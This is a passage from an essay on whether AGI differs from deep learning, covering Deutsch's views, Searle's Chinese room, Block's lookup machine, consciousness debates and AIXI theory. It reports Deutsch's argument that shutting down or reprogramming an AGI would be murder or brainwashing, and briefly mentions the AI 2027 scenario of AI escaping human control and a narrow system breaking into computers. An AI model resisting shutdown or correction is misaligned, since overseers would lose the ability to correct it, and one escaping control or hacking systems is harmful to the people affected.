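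Deutsch responds that there is no such test for explanations. Observations can refute a theory, but any number of worthless theories agree with all the observations. In the Sana interview, he mentions the idea that we are all a dream inside a giant cabbage. No observation contradicts this, and nothing favours it over countless similar suggestions. People reject it by using standards of good explanation, which they also have to invent and revise. Deutsch writes in the 2019 essay that "Objectives are ideas like any others". He makes a similar point about independence of mind by imagining disobedience as a compulsory school subject, in which pupils would be obeying by sitting the end-of-term test.

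If Popper is right about knowledge, this shows that no fixed score can define good thinking. Step 5 requires more, because a score can be useful in training without defining the target, as long as better programs tend to score higher. Another reader in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* gave the example of the halting problem. No program can correctly predict, for every other program, whether it will eventually halt. But one could still breed better predictors with an incomplete test, by running the other programs for a limited time and penalising any predictor that turns out to be wrong.

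Deutsch considers one scheme of this kind, in which an AI improves through conversations with human judges on the internet until it becomes an AGI. He replies that this assumes a program is closer to being a person the longer it keeps a judge unsure, and he sees no reason to expect that. His objection is a good reason to doubt the scheme, but it doesn't prove it would fail.

He also asks whether AGIs could evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual environment. His main objection is that the experiment, if it succeeded, would be the most immoral in history because of the suffering involved. He does not argue that success is impossible. If it did succeed, an automatic process would have produced an AGI without anyone specifying its thoughts or understanding its program. That possibility casts doubt on step 5 as a claim about what optimisation can produce.

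### What to look for inside a program

If an AGI and a language model are both programs, they must differ in some way that Deutsch ought to be able to describe. Gustav Söderström, the Spotify executive in the Sana interview, pressed him on this. He said that language models produce much the same output as people and that their designers loosely copied the biological neuron, and he asked whether the simplest explanation is that the models do what we do.

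Deutsch denied this, pointing out that much of what people do requires no creativity either. When he adds 357 to 753, he is playing a mindless game with a well-defined objective, whereas a gardener works out what the garden should be while working on it. On this view, a language model's output resembles ours partly because much of ours only applies existing knowledge. That is possible, but it doesn't help anyone decide which outputs are creative and which only apply existing knowledge.

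Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, then asked what would count as a sign of AGI. Deutsch said the sign would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it, rather than anything in the machine. He similarly told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, because "you can't prove something about something that you can't define."

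This restricts Deutsch as much as his opponents. Without a theory that distinguishes creative programs from others, nobody can establish that a trained network isn't creative by examining it. Deutsch can still conjecture that it isn't, since he believes all knowledge is conjectural. But his remark to Sana that language models go in "almost the opposite" direction from AGI is then a guess that can't be tested until someone finds that theory.

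*If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024), a page of quotations from Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, takes its title from a test in the book. Deutsch acknowledges that nobody understands creativity by that test. He calls creativity an unsolved philosophical problem and predicts that programming it will not be difficult once someone has solved the problem.

Deutsch's essays hint that a creative program would produce guesses that were not among its existing ideas, criticise them, and change its own criteria as it went. A researcher could look for signs of each process inside a trained network, although he gives no procedure for recognising them.

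Deutsch adds that no one could prove, from an AGI's initial state, what it would never think. This condition is too weak to identify a thinker. A trivial program that prints every possible string of letters, starting with the shortest, will eventually print every explanation that can be written in those letters, but nothing in the program separates the good explanations from the nonsense.

Deutsch is more specific about good explanations than about creativity. He argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. The giant cabbage fails this test because a giant turnip would do just as well. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, explores how this idea might help AI systems extrapolate beyond their training data, which they struggle to do. Scientific theories sometimes predict things that nobody has observed. Deutsch's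 standard does not rule out learned programs, so if hard-to-vary explanations make such predictions possible, researchers could ask whether a trained network has found a method that works far outside its training examples, and whether slight changes would ruin that method.

### One missing idea or many parts

In the abridged version of his 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch wrote that the field of AGI had made no progress in six decades and that nobody was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He blamed the lack of progress on mistaken ideas about knowledge, especially the idea that a mind turns experiences, rewards and punishments into theories.

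He nevertheless suspected that the solution might be short. He reasoned that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore concluded that "just a single idea" might be missing. He later told Naval that he could write an AGI program on his present computer if only he knew how. This makes him wary of proposals to regulate AGI, which he fears might stop him from working on it at home.

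The argument from DNA is weaker than it looks. A reader in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* noted that intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees have three. The fourth could be small, but it would be useless to a programmer without the other three.

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI himself, published a reply to Deutsch in 2012. He agreed that AGI is possible but thought it had not been built yet because computers were too weak, the field had very little money, and integrating many different components into one system was hard. He thought intelligence depends on how such components work together, so he did not expect a single philosophical discovery to produce it.

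Since then, computers have become much more powerful, investment has grown enormously, and AI systems have improved greatly. This supports Goertzel on the importance of hardware and money. It supports him less on integration, because the largest gains have come from training big networks rather than from joining many specialised components. Deutsch can accept all of this. He says that language models have perhaps doubled his writing speed, and he expects them to improve further. But according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He does accept one test of performance, which Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed. The Decoder reports that he would find it convincing evidence of general intelligence if a future model solved quantum gravity and explained why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. This is hard to reconcile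 with his remark to Sana that the sign of AGI would be a theory, but it means that a machine's performance could in principle count against his argument.

### An AGI as a person

Deutsch uses "person" for any entity that can create new explanations. In the essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that to deny that a program is a person because of its chemical composition would be racism in favour of organic brains. An AGI would therefore have rights. The person would be the running program, so taking away its computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. Reprogramming it while it ran would be educating it, and treating it like any other software would be brainwashing and slavery. He thinks creating an AGI that can't help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child to lack the capacity to choose a path in life.

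Because programs can be copied, Deutsch asked in 2012 whether two identical copies of an AGI that are still executing the same steps are one person or two, and whether a billion copies should have a billion votes. In his later interviews he is less worried. He says an AGI would own the computer it runs on. If it copied itself there, each copy would have half the memory and processing time, and if it wanted to live on a second computer, somebody would have to buy one. An exact copy would also want the same job as the original. He told Sana that people are economically valuable because they differ from one another, so an AGI would rarely want to clone itself.

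Present-day AI, by contrast, is not a mentally disabled AGI, Deutsch writes, so its makers do not harm it by restricting it further, and there is nothing immoral in giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Few people would disagree about Siri, but extending the argument to every trained system relies on two assumptions.

One assumption is that AGI is a different kind of program from today's machine learning. If some trained network were creative in Deutsch's sense, then by his own principles its makers would have wronged it by training it with rewards and punishments. The other assumption is that people can wrong only those who create explanations. Most of us believe that people can wrong a dog, whether or not it can create explanations, and Deutsch grants that there are reasons to protect things that are not people. If suffering is what matters, we need to know whether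 an AI system has experiences. Deutsch told Sana that he would be surprised if creativity, consciousness and free will turned out to be independent, since they seem to have evolved together, but that nobody will be able to tell without a theory. His guess is reasonable but too uncertain to settle how people should treat all future systems.

### The argument against AI risk

Deutsch thinks AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He argues that faster hardware would not give them a lasting advantage, because people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He expects some AGIs to be criminals, and says courts could punish them with fines, which would reduce their access to computing resources. His main safeguard is to give AGIs full rights and bring them up as members of an open society.

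Brett Hall, who interviewed Deutsch with Naval, has extended these ideas in a long series of videos arguing against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and may escape human control. Other readers of Deutsch make the same case, arguing that a language model remixes existing text and will remain a tool, because making it larger will not turn it into an explainer. A real AGI, in their view, would be a person and would reach its moral ideas as it reached its scientific ones, through conjecture and criticism, so an AGI that surpassed us in understanding should also surpass us morally. They conclude that neither a language model nor an AGI would be a superhuman intellect pursuing a monstrous goal.

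Critics reply that an AI system can be capable enough to cause harm without having explanatory universality. Deutsch's own example of a chess engine supports them. The engine can't ask itself whether winning is worthwhile, but it beats people who can, and its opponents can predict that it will win even though they can't predict its moves. An AI system equally good at breaking into computers could cause great damage in pursuit of a fixed goal, whether or not it was a person.

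Deutsch's partial answer is that the more a mind is limited to a single purpose, the worse it becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. People could then defeat such a system by doing something it was not prepared for. They might well succeed in a long conflict, but a short one could be over before they had invented anything. Researchers also have to find out by experiment how well a trained system copes with unforeseen difficulties.

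The part of the dilemma about real AGIs is also weak. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that a single exceptionally creative person who turned to evil could do enormous harm. If AGIs are people, some may also turn to evil, and their talent for explanation will make them more dangerous.

Hall's supporters also dismiss forecasts such as *AI 2027* as prophecy. They cite Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it. This is a sound objection to forecasts that depend on the content of future theories, but people can still use what similar systems have done to estimate what a system will be able to do. Some of the same writers also predict that AI will remain a tool and will cause no long-term unemployment, and Popper's argument would count against those forecasts as much as against confident forecasts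 of disaster.

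## Two thought experiments about minds as software

Turing and Deutsch both assume that a machine running the right program would think. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) denied that running any program could be enough for thought. A year later, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defended the narrower claim that a machine could say all the right things and still be unintelligent because of how it produced them. Turing and Deutsch's assumption is false if Searle is right. Block's claim is compatible with their assumption, but it implies that we can't tell from behaviour alone which programs are minds.

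### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts claimed that the computer literally understood the story. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers only as tools for studying minds.

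Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

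The argument has four premises:

1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow any such program, including one that answers questions as well as a native speaker.
3. That person would still understand no Chinese.
4. If running the program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand.

Therefore, running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

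Searle states the conclusion in terms of "intentionality", the property of mental states of being about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. He adds that processes in the brain produce intentionality. It follows that they don't produce it just by running a program, and that an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He thought such a machine was possible, perhaps with a different chemistry from ours, and objected only to the idea that the program alone would be enough.

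### The systems and robot replies

Critics at Berkeley answered that the person in the room is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. They said the whole system understands Chinese, even though the person doesn't. Similarly, a processor can't play chess by itself, but a computer with a chess program can. The critics were challenging premise 4, because they denied that the person following the rules is the one who ought to understand.

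Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the systems reply say that he would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle responded that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objected that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too.

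Having the man in the room memorise the rules does not settle whether the system understands Chinese. A computer can run a complete simulation of a second computer, and the second may hold an encrypted file that no program on the first can read. A system inside another may therefore have properties that the whole lacks, and vice versa. Saying that the Chinese subsystem knows only squiggles assumes the point in dispute. Critics writing in The New York Review of Books accused Searle of misunderstanding the systems reply, and pointed to his scorn for the idea that "bits of paper" could contribute to understanding. But he was right that the room's good answers are not independent evidence that the system understands, since the argument is about whether good answers are enough. The systems reply shows a gap in Searle's proof but does not establish that the system understands.

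Another group, at Yale, proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be causally connected to the things they stand for. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he sees only more symbols. This has the same weakness as his answer about memorising, because it addresses only whether the person inside understands, not whether the robot does. His more damaging objection was that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. If a program understands only when it has the right connections to the world, the same program could understand in a robot but not in a box, and a mind would be more than software.

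Researchers at Berkeley and MIT suggested simulating every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Their suggestion bears on Deutsch's argument, which starts from the principle that a computer can simulate a brain. In response, Searle imagined a man doing the simulation with water pipes, turning valves according to a book of rules, with one connection for each synapse. He said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle could therefore accept Deutsch's physics and still deny that the simulation would think. On his view, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated brain would copy the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce mental states.

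### What the room would show about AGI

Searle's argument doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program. He applied it to Schank's work and to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena". One could replace the English rules with a list of a neural network's weights and instructions for multiplying and adding. For a network with a trillion weights, a person using each weight once, at one multiplication per second, would need more than 30,000 years to produce a single word. That slowness is a reason to distrust our intuitions about what such a system would be like, but the person would certainly learn no Chinese from the arithmetic.

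The person would not learn Chinese even if the rules were the undiscovered program that Deutsch hopes for. If the argument is sound, it counts against that program as much as against a language model, so it can't show that AGI is a special kind of software. It would refute the claim that general intelligence consists of running a particular kind of program, at least if intelligence includes understanding.

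If AGI means a system that can do what people can do, Searle's Chinese room doesn't rule it out, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A system might meet Chollet's practical criterion for AGI and still understand nothing in Searle's sense.

### Block's conversation machine

Different machines can give the same answers by different principles. This point interested Block, who was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Searle insisted that his own point went beyond this difference between machines.

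He considers every series of sentences that people could type in an hour, a number that is enormous but finite. A large, clever, well-funded team goes through them and records every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep that party consistent, the team might decide to answer as somebody's Aunt Bertha would. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine repeats the search using the whole conversation so far.

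The machine will respond sensibly for the whole hour, but it only compares and copies strings. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

A short conversation is enough to show how large the store would be. Suppose that a conversation is 100 words long and that each word comes from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are 1,000 choices for the first word, 1,000 for the next, and so on:

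1,000¹⁰⁰ = (10³)¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰

This is an upper limit, because most of these strings are gibberish. Storing a tree with a single reply to each possible remark also saves space, because only the interrogator's words then multiply the possibilities. If the interrogator supplies half of the 100 words, the tree needs replies to up to 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, sequences of remarks, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

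Block himself estimated that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. He started from the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences to a conversation. The size did not trouble him because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible.

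In Block's other example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but we can't learn anything about his own ability from them. The example is entirely feasible, and Block had heard that someone had done it.

Block argues that a machine's intelligence depends on how it processes information, not on who or what made it. The conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to do its thinking. His verdict therefore doesn't extend to every machine that people make. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, as ours is despite our parents' efforts. By this standard, the fact that gradient descent produced a program is no evidence either way about its intelligence, and one has to find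 out how the program processes information.

Block's argument also gives only limited support to the difference claim. He imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose minds work by quite different mechanisms. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism, and he doubts that any single kind of processing produces all intelligent behaviour. His argument rules out one kind of program, but it doesn't show that only one kind can be intelligent. To use it against deep learning, one would have to show that training always produces something too much like his machine.

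*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* makes a more basic objection. It argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, an outside observer could in principle recognise the fault. Block had anticipated some attempts to do this. For example, the machine would know nothing about events after its recordings were made, but neither would an intelligent castaway.

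### Whether a language model is a giant table

Block's machine looks up its replies instead of working them out, much as one might look up a sum in an addition table instead of using the method children learn at school. If it stores replies to everything anyone could ask in an hour, no hour-long test will distinguish its answers from those of a program that works them out. After an hour, the machine runs out of stored conversations, but the other program can continue.

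Block points out that people can't continue a conversation forever either. We might if we had unlimited memory and no distractions, but anyone who says this is describing the mechanisms inside us. Block wanted his opponents to admit that those mechanisms are relevant.

The size of a language model limits how closely it can resemble Block's machine. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. A table with independent replies to 10¹⁵⁰ sequences of remarks would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ bits, even if every reply were just yes or no, so the model cannot contain the whole table. If the model responds sensibly across a range of conversations much too large for it to store, it must be working out some of the responses.

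This does not show that it works them out intelligently. A one-line program that answers "Tell me more" to every remark covers all 10³⁰⁰ conversations. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the user's father. Block notes that about 200 lines of code were enough to fool people in short conversations. He suggests that a program combining some stored conversations with tricks like these might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who get bored and misread things.

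A language model could be a much more elaborate hybrid. Two terabytes can hold about two million books of a million characters each, so the model could also have stored the answer to any particular well-known question. The counting argument rules out a complete table but not extensive memorising.

The fact that a table could reproduce a language model's behaviour also does not show that the model is a table. For inputs of limited length, a table could in principle reproduce the behaviour of any computer program, and on Block's account it could do the same for a person over a limited time.

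### Computing without running a program

In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Piccinini separates several claims combined in the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain. Functionalism holds that the mind is the brain's functional organisation, meaning what the brain's parts do and how they affect one another. An engine also has a functional organisation, in which the camshaft lifts a valve to let fuel in, but nobody thinks that the engine is computing.

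Computationalism is the further claim that the brain's organisation is computational. In Piccinini's account, a computing mechanism turns strings of digits into other strings according to a general rule. Each digit must belong to one of a limited number of types that the mechanism can distinguish, but it need not be a numeral.

To run a program, a machine must also contain stored instructions and a processor that performs a particular operation in response to each one. Many calculators and neural networks compute without running a program.

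Piccinini treats a program in this strict sense as a physical part of the computer rather than a description that fits its behaviour. If a fitting description were enough, galaxies would run software, because cosmologists can simulate them. His account also helps explain why the stomach in Searle's example doesn't run a program. A computer model could describe digestion, but food does not arrive as a string of digits, and a stomach isn't precisely sensitive to the order of the bites.

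Whether brains contain stored instructions and processors is a question for neuroscience. If they don't, the slogan would be literally false, but the mind could still be computational. One could not then dismiss a trained network just because its weights are numbers rather than a list of instructions. The weights determine a procedure without listing its steps, and the connections in a brain may do the same.

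Computers can switch between very different tasks because they can load different programs, and Piccinini says this was part of what made the comparison with minds attractive. A theory that gives up the strict sense, and so drops stored programs, needs another explanation of human versatility. Someone who believes that AGI is different from deep learning might propose that brains do run stored programs, that this is why people are so versatile, and that trained networks can't learn to run them. That would be a real difference, but each claim needs evidence, and none of them follows from the idea that minds are computational.

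### Intelligence and consciousness

So far the dispute has been about thinking and understanding. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or tasting coffee. Someone could believe that the right program would be intelligent but would not feel anything.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025), a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. He argues for a form of biological naturalism, in which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely along current trajectories but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or more like a living thing. His view is close to that of Searle, who expected intentionality to depend on biochemistry, as making milk does.

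Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* summarises the argument that some neurons interact with metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps cells alive, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. Copying a brain would therefore be harder than copying its pattern of firings, but a sufficiently detailed simulation could include metabolism. A brain also needs metabolism to do long division, which a calculator does without being alive. A biological naturalist therefore has to show that consciousness, unlike arithmetic, depends on the living process itself.

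Critics of computationalism often point out that a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply, and that one can play a real game on a simulated Atari console. The comment is right that simulating a computation carries it out, so simulating consciousness would produce consciousness if consciousness is a computation. But this doesn't show that consciousness is a computation, and another reader who agreed with the comment had not yet seen a compelling argument for that claim.

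Biologists' examples may also fail to mark a clear boundary. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers Seth's position essential to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and unexpected abilities in very simple systems. If a machine could have the relevant properties without being alive, biological naturalism would rule out consciousness in today's computers but not in every artificial system.

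*Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* describes an intermediate position, in which a functionalist defines pain partly by concrete effects such as screaming and avoiding harm. A robot with the right internal organisation might then feel pain, while a machine that ran the same computation but couldn't act on the world would not. The essay adds that even on a functionalist view, a single giant lookup table is probably too different from us inside to have a mind.

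These positions have different consequences for moral status, which a being has if its treatment matters for its own sake. If biological naturalism is true and only beings with experiences have moral status, then neither a language model nor an AGI running on an ordinary computer would have it, however good its explanations were. Deutsch, who counts anything that creates explanations as a person, would have to reject one of those premises. A simple artificial organism that could feel pain would have moral status even if it could not hold a conversation.

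If running the right computation is enough for consciousness, some software could have moral status, and shutting it down or training it with punishments might harm it. But that software would not have to be generally intelligent, because a narrow system might run the computation that suffering requires while a more intelligent one did not.

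## General intelligence defined as a search over programs

Searle and Block asked what has to happen inside a machine for it to be intelligent. A mathematical theory that began in the 1960s instead defines general intelligence by results, as the ability to collect rewards in a very wide range of environments. In this theory, the ideal general intelligence is an optimiser. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Anyone who thinks that optimisation cannot lead to general intelligence needs to explain what this theory leaves out.

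Ray Solomonoff published the part about prediction in 1964. Starting in 2000, Marcus Hutter extended it to agents that act, and in 2007 he and Shane Legg turned it into a measure of intelligence.

### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose that an unknown program is printing 0s and 1s, and we want to predict the next digit from the string so far, *x*. Solomonoff's method takes account of every program that could have printed *x*, but shorter programs count for more:

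M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*)

Here *p* is a program for a universal machine chosen in advance, called the reference machine, and its length is the number of bits (0s and 1s) in it. The sign Σ means we add up the weights of all programs whose output begins with *x*. The weight of a program is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so a three-bit program has a weight of ½ × ½ × ½, or ⅛. M(*x*) is therefore the chance that the machine's output begins with *x* if coin tosses supply its program. To predict the next digit, we compare M for *x* followed by 0 with M for *x* followed by 1.

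Take just two programs, one 10 bits long and one 30 bits long, and suppose that both fit the data so far. The prior odds in favour of the shorter one are

2⁻¹⁰ : 2⁻³⁰ = 2²⁰ : 1

or 1,048,576 to 1. If the shorter program prints 0 next and the longer one prints 1, the method predicts 0 with near certainty. Now suppose that the digit is a 1. The shorter program can't have produced the data, so its weight drops to zero, and the longer program is the only one left.

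When the sum includes all the other programs again, one alternative to the longer program is the shorter program plus a patch that corrects the digit it got wrong. If the patch takes 15 bits, the patched program is 25 bits long, and the odds are 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, in its favour over the 30-bit program. It soon loses this advantage if it keeps needing exceptions. If it gets another digit wrong and needs a second 15-bit patch, it grows to 40 bits, and the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of the 30-bit program.

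This way of predicting is known as Solomonoff induction. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the number of wrong predictions it makes on any sequence that a program can print is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. To see why the number of mistakes is limited, suppose we always predict the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less, and a correct program of 30 bits always keeps its weight of 2⁻³⁰, so the total can halve at most 30 times. We therefore make at most 30 mistakes, even in a sequence of a trillion digits.

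A different reference machine would give the programs different lengths, but any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter program. If the interpreter takes 200 bits, any program can be converted with at most 200 extra bits, and the limit on mistakes rises by at most 200.

### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Hutter's agent also acts, and he called it AIXI, after AI and the Greek letter ξ (xi). At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. The Legg-Hutter measure gives each policy a score:

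Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the policy, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- ν (nu) is an environment. The sum runs over all computable environments.
- K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment, so simple environments count for more.
- V(π, ν) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Later rewards usually count for less, which keeps the total finite.

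Suppose environment A takes 3 bits to specify and environment B takes 5, so their weights are ⅛ and 1/32. A specialist that earns 1 in A and nothing in B scores 0.125. A more versatile agent that earns 0.6 in A and 1 in B scores 0.075 + 0.031, or about 0.106. The specialist scores higher because A counts four times as much as B.

AIXI is the policy with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, reduces the weight of those that fit its observations badly, and plans its actions using the resulting weighted average. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, points out that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. It tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and stops exploring when it is certain enough about its environment.

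AIXI has to learn which game it is playing and what earns rewards, which makes it much more flexible than the chess engine in Deutsch's example. But like the engine, it can't replace its goal with another, so Deutsch would not count it as an AGI, however high its score.

The score also depends only on the actions a policy takes. Over a limited lifetime, a giant table like Block's conversation machine would earn the same score as AIXI if it listed the same actions. AIXI searches over programs by definition, but the measure doesn't require an intelligent agent to do so, so it doesn't support the claim that general intelligence is one particular kind of program.

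### What AIXI can and cannot achieve

No agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI over all computable environments with the weights above, but an agent designed for a single environment may beat it there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because Google's system starts with much knowledge about our world. Genewein and colleagues answer that AIXI is a learning method, so a fair comparison would first give it the data on which the other system trained. Even then, a specialist might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to do better only as the tests widen towards all computable tasks.

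Nobody can build AIXI, because nobody can calculate M(*x*) exactly. That would require knowing which programs ever print *x*, and no general method can determine this, just as none can solve the halting problem. A computer can improve an estimate by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints *x*. The estimate never falls, but there is no way to know how far it remains below M(*x*). The search is also too slow to be useful, since there are about a billion strings of 30 bits to try and about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. Researchers have devised computable variants, such as one with a "speed prior" that favours fast programs, but Genewein and colleagues consider them impractical.

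AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, or consider that it might meet another AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI itself is not. A 2025 extension of the theory lets an agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

### The choice of reference machine

In the example with two environments, suppose a different reference machine needs 5 bits to specify A and 3 to specify B. The specialist's score falls from 0.125 to 0.031 and the versatile agent's rises from 0.106 to 0.144, so the versatile agent now ranks higher. Prediction still works after a change of machine because the number of mistakes is limited. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

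Their most striking construction makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy, such as always pulling the left of two levers. They choose the weights so that one environment dominates all the others. This environment behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the agent pulls the left lever, but after any other action it gives no reward ever again, which they call going to hell. Suppose it has 100 times the weight of all the other environments combined. The expected value of pulling the right lever is then at most 1/101, or about 0.01, even if every other environment would give the maximum reward. If the left lever's expected value is 0.2, AIXI will keep pulling it.

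Experience can't correct the mistake, because while AIXI pulls the left lever, the hellish environment makes exactly the same predictions as the usual mixture, so no observation counts against it. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem because it observes the next digit whatever it predicts, whereas AIXI never observes the result of an action it doesn't take.

In another construction, the reference machine uses the first *m* bits of each program to decide which of the agent's first *m* actions to replace with their opposites. Coin tosses supply these bits, so every pattern of reversals is equally likely, and the agent's choices don't affect what it can expect. If the agent cares only about those *m* steps, all policies are equally good. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, because even its shortest program is longer than *m* bits.

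"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Depending on the universal Turing machine chosen to define the measure, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But the paper shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because whenever two policies act differently, some computable environment rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second's.

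AIXI may still be useful as a standard, and researchers can reduce the damage from a poor choice of reference machine by making the agent explore more. But there is no known natural choice, and Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of finding one. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That is sensible advice, but it relies on knowledge of our own world for part of what the mathematics was supposed to provide.

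### Whether updating can produce a new theory

Deutsch raises a more basic objection, that updating probabilities is only a way to choose among existing guesses, whereas the hard part of thinking is making new ones.

The obvious reply is that Solomonoff's list already contains every computable hypothesis. If a future theory of dark matter makes computable predictions, some program on the list computes them, and that program had a positive weight before any physicist thought of the theory. The weights also answer part of Deutsch's complaint that any number of worthless theories fit the observations. A program that computes the laws of physics and also describes a giant cabbage that doesn't affect the predictions is longer than one that only computes the laws. If the cabbage takes 20 extra bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

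However, a program can predict something without explaining it. One can predict the tides at a harbour by adding together a few dozen regular waves and adjusting their heights to match past records. This works well without reference to the Moon's gravity, but it doesn't explain why there are tides or predict them at a harbour with no records. If the only data came from one harbour, Solomonoff's method might give most of the weight to a program like this.

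A defender can answer that the data should be more varied. Given records of many harbours, planets and falling stones, a program that uses the law of gravity once would be shorter than one with a separate set of waves for everything. This is plausible, and it suggests that preferring short programs often favours the ones that capture real causes, though this isn't guaranteed. But even a program that contains the law of gravity contains it as a string of bits. Somebody would still have to work out what the bits mean, just as a clerk who copied out an alien physicist's theory would still have to work out what the theory means.

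The reply also assumes an ideal predictor that has the whole infinite list of programs available. A real learner can test only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs a way to find promising ones, which brings back Deutsch's question about where guesses come from. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, has proposed that real systems may face an "abstraction barrier". Isshiki (2026) explains this idea with an example in *"After AGI" as Google DeepMind Pictures It*, a Japanese guide to the report. A model trained only on science from before Newton would be unlikely to reach general relativity, because it would lack the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. It would have to test new concepts in the physical world, which takes time.

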